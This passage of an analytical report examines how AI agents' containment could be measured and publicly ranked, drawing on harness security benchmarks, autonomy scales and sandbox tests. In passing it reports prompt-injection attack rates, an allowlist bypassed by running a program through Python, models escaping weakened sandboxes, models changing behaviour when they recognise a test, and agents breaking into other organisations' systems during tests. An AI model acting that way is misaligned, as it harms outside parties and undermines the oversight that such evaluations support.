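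The scale describes how little an agent involves its user. It doesn't cover what the agent can access, which Feng and colleagues treat as a separate property. In their example, an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and very little power to do harm. Likewise, the accountant's two agents that never asked for approval would be at the same level, although one ran in a sandbox and the other could empty her bank account.

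Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent anywhere from level 2 to level 4, depending on the task. Other researchers number their levels differently, so a label that read "level 3" would need to name its scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one in which "consultant" is the AI's role at level 2, while for Feng and colleagues it is the user's role at level 3.

Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates" based on the levels. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, a working copy of the agent and evidence that it stays at or below a certain level. The outside body would run its own private tests and certify a maximum level. The certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so a developer who added a tool for editing databases would have to renew it. Frequent renewals could be a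 heavy burden for a project that changes as fast as OpenClaw, although Feng and colleagues would allow a faster check for minor updates. No organisation seems to issue these certificates yet. The levels themselves are more widely used, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to help companies classify the risk of agents they build for their own use.

The proposed test for assigning an autonomy level partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails, a user gives it more and more help until it reaches a pass mark, and the least help it needs determines its level. An incompetent agent that never asks permission would fail alone and could get a low level, even though nothing stops it from acting. Giving it a better model would raise its level without any change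 to its permissions.

### Scoring an agent from its code

Reading an agent's code costs less than running it and can't cause an accident. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* on ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source agent framework. Three researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Applications rated "higher" |
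|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code | 8 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing | Docker container | Internet and the local machine | 7 |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 7 |
| Coordination of agents | Fixed in advance | Flexible but finite | No set end | 3 |
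| Visibility | Dashboards or explanations | Logs | No logs | 0 |

AutoGen Studio, for example, rated "higher" on actions, environment and human involvement, as did four of the other nine applications. The ratings describe what an application makes possible, which isn't always its default. AutoGen Studio lets users choose whether code runs inside a container.

The raters agreed reasonably well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on actions, the attribute closest to authority, was only 0.30, partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to spot. Two applications, Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama, each have one component that consults a person and others that act without doing so, yet Dream Team was rated as never consulting the user and GraphRag_Ollama as always consulting. The person's role in each application may explain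 some of the difference, but a public score would need clearer rules.

A more recent study, *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), comes much closer to comparing default configurations. It checked 40 coding harnesses for ten security mechanisms, using code and documentation up to 31 August 2026. Two people and three language models judged whether each mechanism was permanently on, on by default, off by default or absent, or whether the evidence was insufficient to tell.

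They confirmed 205 mechanisms, of which 109 were off by default. That count overstates how permissive the harnesses are, because one of the ten types of mechanism is auto-approve, which removes a check instead of adding one. Auto-approve was off by default in 26 of the 30 harnesses confirmed to have it, and on in the other four. Excluding it, 83 of 175 mechanisms (47%) were off by default. Read-only mode, which prevents an agent from making lasting changes, was off by default in 30 of 31 harnesses. Logging of the agent's actions, which restricts nothing, was on by default in 20 of 22.

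The judges couldn't settle 53% of the entries for closed-source harnesses, compared with 16% for open-source ones. Anyone ranking agents by this method would have to decide how to treat companies that don't publish enough to be rated. The study also excludes general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes.

Zhu and colleagues list GitHub stars for most of the open-source harnesses next to their ratings. Readers could use this data to check whether more popular harnesses have looser defaults, though that isn't one of the study's research questions.

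### Tests of the harness

A documented protection may not work, so Zhu and colleagues also tested six of the harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All six ran the same model, GLM-5.2, so that differences in the results would come from the harness. The researchers gave each one ordinary programming tasks, with some of the surrounding material designed to mislead the agent into unauthorised actions. They measured how much of the legitimate work it finished and how many of the planned attacks succeeded. They switched one setting at a time to measure its effect.

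| Setting switched on | Change in attack success | Change in legitimate work completed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | +66.4 points | +18.3 points |
| Network isolation | −56.3 points | −24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 points | −34.0 points |
| List of allowed commands | −48.1 points | −1.5 points |
| List of blocked commands | −40.4 points | +5.2 points |

Network isolation cut attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also stopped tasks that needed the network. The lists of allowed and blocked commands prevented little or no useful work. Blocking a bad command sometimes improved the result, because the attack would have spoiled the work. Each setting had its own set of tasks, so the results don't show which protection is best overall.

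With auto-approve on, 95.6% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 29.2% when it was off and another language model acted as the reviewer. Human reviewers may do much worse than the model, since few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command. For a user who approves prompts without reading them, the success rate with auto-approve off could be closer to 95.6% than to 29.2%. The six harnesses tested had the most complete sets of mechanisms among the open-source ones, so the other 34 may do worse.

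Other harness tests don't cover the default configuration. *HarnessSafe* (2026) has 328 test cases and covers Hermes Agent, but it runs every harness in the most permissive approval mode that works without a person. This makes the test practical to automate and may match the way many people use these products, but it can't measure how much the default approval prompts protect a new user.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much containment reduces agents' success on programming tasks. It tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then with limited network access, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. Under these restrictions, success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. Seven tasks became impossible, which alone could account for a loss of up to 7.9 points.

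The average cost per task also rose for all 12, by between 16% and 167%. Agents often kept trying after the system blocked them, which suggests that strict containment can raise an agent's token count. If so, the calls a contained agent wasted on blocked actions would count in its favour in a token ranking. Its real popularity could fall, however, because its users would be paying more for fewer finished tasks.

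### Tests of the model

Some well-known safety tests measure what a model chooses to do. AgentHarm scores whether models refuse malicious tasks, and *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether an agent doing security work stays within the boundaries its user has stated. ScopeBench runs each scenario once without boundaries, to measure what the agent can do, and once with them. Another AI system then checks the full record of the run with boundaries for violations, because an agent that fails the task may still have broken the rules. In every scenario, the agent can reach the goal only by disobeying the user, so violation rates are higher than they would be in work where a permitted route exists.

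A good result on such a test depends on the model's output, so it isn't containment in the strict sense. It also may not carry over to another harness, because the harness can greatly affect how a model performs. When Davidovich and colleagues moved GPT-5.6 Luna from Codex to Grok Build, its success rate without restrictions fell from 71.9% to 34.5%.

Anthropic's sandbox figures are also about models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the company's November results from tests in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

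That is a large improvement, and it matters because real sandboxes have gaps too. But the figures don't measure the security of any sandbox a customer can use. The accountant's files could be safer if she ran Mythos 5 in a well-built sandbox than if she ran Mythos 5.2 without one. Anthropic also offers Mythos only to approved organisations. Everyone else gets Fable, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

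A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's general behaviour tests, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore come from better recognition of tests, though nobody has shown this.

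The rate also depends heavily on the test. In a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and that the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The 21% and 39% figures come from tests that gave the same model different opportunities to overstep, so neither is its general "escape rate".

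### Labels in the skill marketplace

The big advantage of ClawHub's labels over all of these measures is that users see them while choosing what to install. But they cover skills, not the agents that run them. The labels also show how easily two reasonable measures can disagree.

Rotifer's scanner looks for risky patterns in code and grades skills from A to D. Rotifer compared its grades for ClawHub's 50 most downloaded skills with a public list that marks each skill "OK" or "Suspicious", based on OpenClaw's analysis of behaviour. Nine of the 39 skills graded A were marked "Suspicious", as were six of the nine with lower grades. One of the two skills graded D was marked "OK", although its code can run system commands and rewrite itself. Rotifer accepts that these abilities match the skill's stated purpose.

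One of those labels could help users who want a trustworthy author, and the other could help users who want a skill with little access, but neither fully describes a skill's authority. In Rotifer's sample, 30 of the 48 skills still available contained only written instructions. A code scanner finds no problems in such a skill, but the instructions can still lead an agent to use a shell or a password it already has. The skill's own list of tools is often incomplete too, because authors leave out access that their skills use.

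OpenClaw has a "public maturity scorecard" covering the whole project. Its comparison with Hermes mentions the scorecard under governance, not security. A scorecard for one project can't show whether its rivals are better contained. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes lists of the most serious risks in AI applications and agents. These are useful checklists for developers, but they rank types of risk and don't score products.

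### Incidents and vulnerability counts

Past failures are a less objective measure than they may look, because the number on record depends on how hard people have looked. A company that never searched could report zero. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July, the company searched about 141,000 records of tests and reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, it found a fourth case, from January, in records that the search had missed, so the count rose by a third without any new break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

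It is also unclear what to count as an incident. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents worked together during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. This could be counted as one incident or thousands. Three outside researchers had six days to investigate and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, including one that had taken part in the attack. They concentrated on a single week, though OpenAI had seen signs of similar behaviour since May. The Anthropic and OpenAI cases also happened in tests, so they are weak evidence about the default settings of products on sale.

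Counts of published vulnerabilities have the same problem. The count is roughly the number of flaws multiplied by the share that people have found and reported. Suppose one agent has 20 flaws and an active security team that publishes 80% of them, while another has 100 flaws but hardly anyone looking for them, so only 10% are published. The first agent has 16 published flaws and the second has 10. If both developers fix every published flaw, the first agent has 4 left and the second has 90, yet a ranking by fewest published flaws would place the second agent higher.

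Popularity makes this worse, since a widely used agent attracts more researchers. Disclosure programmes, including rewards for reporting flaws, have the same effect, and Staufer and colleagues found them for 18 of their 30 agents. The OpenClaw project warns in its own comparison that such counts "are not a safety score". The argument is sound, although OpenClaw benefits from it because it publishes its own flaws.

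Vulnerability counts also miss most of what makes an agent permissive. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent. If developers design an agent to be able to delete any file on the accountant's computer, that ability is not a flaw, so it isn't counted.

### What is still missing

A measure of containment would have to compare deployed agents with their default settings, keep up with new versions, and appear where people choose an agent to counterbalance a usage ranking. No existing measure seems to do all three.

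| Measure | What it covers | Rates default settings? | Latest data | Visible when choosing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index | 30 agents | In part | December 2025 | No |
| Autonomy certificates | Nothing yet | No, the maximum level | Proposal from 2025 | No |
| Code scoring by Cihon and colleagues | 10 applications | No | Pilot from 2025 | No |
| Ratings by Zhu and colleagues | 40 coding harnesses | Yes | August 2026 | No |
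| Anthropic's sandbox rates | Its own models | No | November 2026 | No |
| ClawHub's labels | Skills | No | Updated as skills change | Yes |

The ratings by Zhu and colleagues are the best starting point, but they are a snapshot of software that changes every week. They record whether each protection exists and is turned on, but don't combine the ten results into a summary that buyers could compare quickly.

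*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) argues that research needs testable, comparable claims about containment. It says that anyone testing powerful agents should state the exact configuration, including the tools, privileges, network access and kind of attack considered, and give a measured or justified limit on the chance of escape. Developers of ordinary agents rarely publish anything this specific.

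## How could a public containment ranking be built, and how might it fail?

A useful containment ranking would show how much an agent can do beyond its job, and whether anything besides the model's good behaviour limits it. Researchers have published many of the parts for such a ranking, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for judging these limits. The design below takes its measure of excess authority from a published benchmark. The set of four measures, the pass mark and the three example agents are illustrations that nobody has tried in practice.

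### What one entry should describe

The name "OpenClaw" is too vague for a ranking entry. According to OpenClaw's documentation, plugins let it hand work to Codex's or Claude Code's harness, each of which has its own checks. An entry should therefore list the harness, its exact version, the model, and the settings a user gets by accepting every suggestion during installation.

Each entry should include the model because some harnesses use a model to decide which actions to allow. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested one such permission checker with two models. The checker let through 8% of the authority that tasks didn't need, weighted by harm, when it used Claude Sonnet 5, and 13% when it used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

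An agent's settings can matter as much as its type. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) covers AIRQ, a security ranking of 100 agents. One platform's score could vary more between builds than average scores varied between whole classes of agent. AIRQ's makers advise buyers to score a product's default settings and their own settings separately. A public ranking can cover only the defaults, since its makers can't see how each customer has set up the agent. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* also scores the defaults, and gives no credit for protections that a user has to switch on.

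### Four things to measure

| Measure | How to obtain it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Authority at installation | List what a new installation can reach, weighted by possible harm | Similar to AIRQ's "blast radius" |
| Irreversible actions that need approval | Attempt each kind and record whether the harness asks first | Illustration |
| Enforcement outside the model | Replace the model with a script that attempts forbidden actions, and count how many fail | Illustration |
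| Excess authority | Offer the agent's controls actions that a fixed set of tasks doesn't need, and record which they allow | Sharma and colleagues |

Nearly all software has more authority than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed. A pass-or-fail test would fail almost every agent, so a ranking has to measure how much excess authority each one has.

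Sharma and colleagues do this with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a security benchmark with simulated banking, travel and office services. In one task, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The agent needs to change standing order 7 to the new amount. The same tool could also redirect standing order 6 to a stranger's account, which the task doesn't require. The researchers present each action to the agent's permission system and record whether the system would allow it, without waiting for a model to attempt the redirect.

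Each unneeded action has a weight. Reading a private file counts 1, a reversible action that affects someone else 3, an irreversible action that affects only the user 9, and an irreversible one that involves other people or money 27. The score is:

Excess authority = total weight of unneeded actions allowed ÷ total weight of unneeded actions offered

With one action of each kind, the total weight is 40. A system that blocks everything except the payment scores 27/40, or 68%. One that blocks only the payment scores 13/40, or 33%.

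On the full set of tests, a simple rule that allowed the right tools with any recipient or amount scored 36%, and a rule written from the answer key scored 0.2%. Four research systems, using Claude Sonnet 5, scored between 8% and 11%. Claude Code's auto mode scored 30%, though the researchers could score it only on actions its model attempted.

The method would need changes for a public ranking. It tests a permission system on simulated services, while a ranking would have to test an installed agent along with its sandbox. AgentDojo's own checks also confirmed only 27% of the labels for whether a task needs an action. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found that some tasks have more than one smallest sufficient set of permissions, so a fair test would compare an agent's permissions with the closest such set. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal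 and MCP Agents* (2026) has a related idea, a "sufficient-authority envelope" for each task, with penalties only for exceeding it.

Approval prompts should not reduce the excess-authority score, because a person can approve anything. They have their own measure.

### Three invented agents

Suppose three bookkeeping agents, Alder, Birch and Cedar, run the same model on 100 typical tasks. A tester approves whatever each task needs, an arrangement borrowed from Feng and colleagues. Alder asks for approval for nearly everything but has no sandbox. Birch rarely asks and works in a tight sandbox. Cedar combines some approval requests with some sandboxing.

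| Measure | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority at installation (0–100) | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Irreversible actions that need approval | 95% | 20% | 60% |
| Forbidden actions blocked outside the model | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| Excess authority | 60% | 15% | 35% |

A single score could be a weighted average of these rows, with the first and last subtracted from 100 so that higher is always better.

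| Weights | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for each measure | 46 | 66 | 61 |
| 55% for approval, 15% for each of the others | 66 | 48 | 61 |

The order reverses completely. Alder overtakes Birch once approval counts for about 41% of the total. Someone who trusts people to read prompts could defend the second set of weights, but someone who has watched people approve them without reading would prefer the first.

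Published results have the same problem. The permission checker that Sharma and colleagues tested with two models has the least excess authority of the four research systems under Claude Sonnet 5. If every unneeded action counts equally, it has the most, at 21%, because much of what it lets through is fairly harmless. In *HarnessSafe*, Codex has the best overall safety score, 62.3, and leads in five of seven categories, but it comes last on attacks through skills, with 47.0 against Claude Code's 70.0. A user who installs a lot of skills has good reason not to choose by the overall score.

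A formula can also contain a value judgement that few readers would notice. AIRQ combines attack surface (*A*, how easily an attacker can get in), blast radius (*B*, how much damage a hijacked agent could do) and defence (*D*):

Score = *B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) ÷ (*A* + 5)

A higher AIRQ score is supposed to be better, but the score rises with the blast radius, *B*. An agent with a large attack surface of 8, a weak defence of 3 and a blast radius of 8 scores 5.2, which AIRQ labels "low risk". If its developers halve the blast radius and change nothing else, it scores 2.6, which AIRQ labels "critical risk". Adversa AI explains that the score is meant to reward capability that comes with good defences. That may suit a company deciding how much to automate, but it would be a bad containment score.

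### Task success against excess authority

A chart avoids most of these choices about weights. It has excess authority along the bottom and completed tasks up the side, so the best agents are at the top left. One agent beats another if it completes more tasks with less excess authority. The table adds a fourth agent, Idle, which refuses every request.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Excess authority | Beaten on both by |
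|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 78% | 60% | Cedar |
| Birch | 74% | 15% | No one |
| Cedar | 85% | 35% | No one |
| Idle | 0% | 0% | No one |

Alder is worse than Cedar on both counts, even though it ranked first under the second set of weights. Birch and Cedar are both reasonable choices. Cedar finishes 11 more tasks per hundred than Birch but has 20 points more excess authority. Whether the extra tasks justify the extra authority depends on what the accountant has on her computer.

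Idle is a problem because it has zero excess authority, the lowest possible amount, so no agent can beat it on both. It would also get full marks on all four measures. Something similar happened when Zhu and colleagues marked a project folder as untrusted in their tests. Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 trials, so it blocked every attack but completed no work.

The simplest remedy is a pass mark, such as requiring an agent to complete at least three-quarters of the tasks that the same model completes without restrictions. If that model completes 92, the pass mark is 69, which excludes Idle and keeps the other three. The three-quarters threshold is also a judgement, but readers can see and debate it more easily than a set of weights.

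A ranking based on excess authority alone would hide large differences in usefulness. Two of the systems that Sharma and colleagues tested had almost equal excess authority, 10.3% and 11.1%, but an agent completed 88% of ordinary tasks with the first and 51% with the second.

If Alder and Cedar each attempt 100 tasks once, the 7-point gap between them has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues found that the uncertainty ranges for their four research systems all overlapped. An accurate ranking would therefore have many ties and publish the uncertainty ranges next to the scores.

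### Four ways to get the data

| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers declare their defaults | Very low | Developers can leave things out |
| Software inspects the code | Low | Misses how the parts behave together, and can't see closed code |
| Outsiders run tests | Moderate for computing, high for expert time | Covers only the chosen tasks and versions |
| Users share their settings | Low once built | Volunteers may be unusual, and the data is sensitive |

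A declaration is more useful if others can check it. OpenClaw ties its comparison with Hermes to specific versions of both programs' code. Zhu and colleagues want all developers to publish such descriptions for each version and to display the settings actually in force, so that users can check them. Unchecked declarations are weak evidence, because skill authors often understate what their skills can do. Only 17% of the credit that AIRQ gave agents for their defences was independently verified, according to Help Net Security.

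Code inspection can cover many products quickly, but its results depend on how the inspector defines each category. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven harnesses' source code, listed OpenClaw's sandboxing as "None" in July. By late August, OpenClaw's documentation described a sandbox that users can turn on. Both descriptions could be accurate for a new installation, but a buyer willing to change a setting would want to know that the sandbox is available.

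Different kinds of automated check also find different problems. Pandey and colleagues tested skills by reading their code and by running them in a sandbox. Of the 3,339 skills that either method flagged as risky, only 978 were flagged by both. Some skills included a setup script that changed the agent's permanent configuration, but their instructions didn't mention the script, so it never ran in the sandbox and could only be found by reading the code.

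Testing catches limits that seem sound but don't work. Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen Code a list of permitted commands, and it correctly blocked a malicious program, but the agent then ran the same program through Python, which was on the list. They also tested settings that restrict which files an agent can change. A checklist would have rated Codex and Claude Code the same on this restriction, though it cut successful attacks from 100% to zero in Codex, while 97.5% succeeded in Claude Code with or without it.

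The computing for such tests is affordable. Zhu and colleagues ran 2,500 trials across six harnesses, using 589 hours of agent time and about 2.2 billion tokens. That many tokens would cost roughly $1,000 to $1,500 at Claude Sonnet 5's prices with caching. Expert time probably costs more, since engineers had to design 23 tasks with realistic attacks and at least two other researchers had to check each one.

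None of these three methods shows how many people keep the default settings, but telemetry (usage data that software sends back to its developer) could. By default, however, an OpenClaw installation contacts the project only to check for a new version, and self-hosted Hermes sends no telemetry. Many people host their own agent for that privacy. An opt-in report could include only the version and three or four settings, with no record of what the agent did. Even so, people who agree to share their settings may be more or less careful than average.

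A practical ranking would probably combine the methods. Developers would declare their defaults, software would check the declaration at every release, and outsiders would test the most popular agents and a random sample of the rest.

### How the ranking could go wrong

Developers who knew the 100 bookkeeping tasks could design for the test by writing narrow permissions for those tasks and leaving everything else open. Car makers did something similar with crash tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, began crashing cars into a barrier that struck only the front corner on the driver's side. Four years later, it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with its top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn the same rating on that side.

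Zhu and colleagues have published their tasks, which helps other researchers but also helps any developer who wants to tune a harness to them. Secret tasks that change regularly would make such tuning harder, but outsiders could not check the results as easily. One compromise is to publish each set of tasks when its replacement comes into use.

The approval measure is the easiest to game. A developer can raise it by adding prompts, which tired users then approve without reading. AIRQ limits this by giving approval controls at most 1 point out of 3 if a user can switch them off in one step. Claude Code and Hermes both have such a switch, so the measure would hardly distinguish between them under that rule. It may be better to publish the number of prompts per task as a burden on the user and leave it out of any containment score.

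Strict defaults can also backfire if users turn them off. Suppose full access gives either Birch or Cedar 90% excess authority. If 40% of Birch's users switch to full access, its average across users is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 90 = 45%. If only 5% of Cedar's users do so, its average is about 38%. Without data on users' settings, a ranking would put Birch first because it is much better contained when installed, even though Cedar is better contained in actual use.

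Results also go out of date. Adversa AI considers quarterly reassessment the minimum. At that rate, twelve of every thirteen versions of an agent released weekly would carry an older version's grade. Pandey and colleagues suggest tying each security profile to the exact version inspected and having the assessor sign the profile. The ranking's operators could do the same, mark the grade "out of date" after a new release, and retest early if the code that handles permissions has changed.

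An evaluator that depends on developers' fees also has a reason to please them. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. A containment ranking could likewise have all listed developers pay into one fund and give them no say in who tests them.

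Security companies may have other interests. Help Net Security describes AIRQ as the work of independent researchers, but Adversa AI, a security company, publishes the method on its website. That connection is a good reason to publish enough data for others to repeat the scoring, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

### Would people pay attention to it?

Phone apps provide the most direct evidence. In December 2020 Apple began requiring developers to fill in a standard privacy label describing the data their apps collect. Bian, Ma and Tang (2024), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared iPhone apps with their Android versions. After the label appeared, the average iPhone app's weekly downloads fell by 14% relative to the Android version, and its revenue fell by 15%. The drop was larger for apps that collected more sensitive data and for those with close substitutes.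 Bian and colleagues could separate the labels' effect from other market changes partly because apps got their labels at different times.

This is encouraging, since agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes are fairly close substitutes. But the average app lost downloads too, so some people may have installed fewer apps instead of switching to more private ones. Privacy is also easier to understand than containment. Most people know what it means for an app to collect their location, but far fewer know what it means for an agent to run commands outside a sandbox.

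Apple's privacy labels also show how a scheme can influence people without being reliable. According to *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022), developers write the labels themselves and Apple doesn't check them. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) adds that users tend to assume someone has checked them. It also criticises the labels for appearing so far down the page that people may install an app without seeing them, and for offering no way to compare two apps. Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, found that developers who collect more intrusive data are strategic about their updates. Apple asked for a label only when a developer released a new app or a new version, so one obvious tactic was to delay updating.

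Open-source software has a closer equivalent in the OpenSSF Scorecard, which automatically rates projects from 0 to 10 on security practices such as reviewing code changes. Nusrat Zahan and colleagues compared these scores with the number of reported vulnerabilities in JavaScript and Python packages. The scores explained only about 9–12% of the variation, and packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities. The practices may still be useful, because well-run projects may find and report more of their flaws. But the result shows how hard it is to prove that a security score predicts anything users care about.

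Crash ratings have been checked against real deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its older frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Deaths are easy to count and car makers can't hide them, but leaks of a client list often go unnoticed, so people would take much longer to trust a containment ranking as much.

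The ranking may not need to affect users much. Popularity and risk seem to be only weakly correlated among skills, at 0.07. If usage and permissiveness are linked as weakly, the earlier selection equation implies that a small penalty on permissiveness would cancel the side effect. An agent one standard deviation more permissive than average would have to spread about 3.5% less.

### Where to put it

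The mildest option is to add a column of containment grades beside the token counts on OpenRouter's app list. Each app would have to report its version, which OpenRouter's current form doesn't ask for, and an outside evaluator would have to supply the grades. OpenRouter couldn't check the settings itself, because it receives the text an agent sends to a model but can't see whether the resulting commands run in a sandbox. The grades would therefore have to describe each version's default settings rather than the settings people use.

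A GitHub project can already show its containment grade as a badge on its own page, but only projects with good grades are likely to do so. GitHub could correct this by showing a grade or "not tested" next to every agent's star count. It would then have to decide which projects count as agents and which evaluators to trust.

A filter requires more from the platform, which has to decide whether to show untested agents. If the filter hides them, people using it won't see a new hobby project until somebody pays to test it. If the filter shows them, a developer who expects a bad grade has a reason to avoid the test. Whether the filter is on by default probably matters most, since many visitors never change such settings.

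The strongest option is to require a minimum grade for listing, which suits skill marketplaces best because they distribute the product themselves. OpenRouter could remove an app from its list, but the app could still send traffic through OpenRouter. OpenRouter would also be penalising a source of revenue, since it earns more when customers spend more.

ClawHub already has much of the necessary infrastructure. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes a series of checks before a skill enters the catalogue, but the findings of one of the main scanners don't block installation by themselves. Users can sometimes install a skill, with a warning, while its scan is pending. A stricter rule wouldn't have to cover every skill. In the sample studied by Pandey and colleagues, 397 of 6,309 skills could both read credentials and send data over the network. They consider that group small enough for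 people to review by hand.

Agents choose software too, as Silverfort's test on ClawHub showed. Feng and colleagues propose storing autonomy certificates in an agent's metadata, where other agents can read them. If ClawHub used a containment grade in ranking its search results, the grade could affect those choices even if no one noticed a label.

OpenRouter could easily test whether a containment column changes which agents people use by showing it to a random half of its visitors for a month. If both halves used the same agents, OpenRouter would need to make the column more prominent, simplify its grade, or consider adding a filter.
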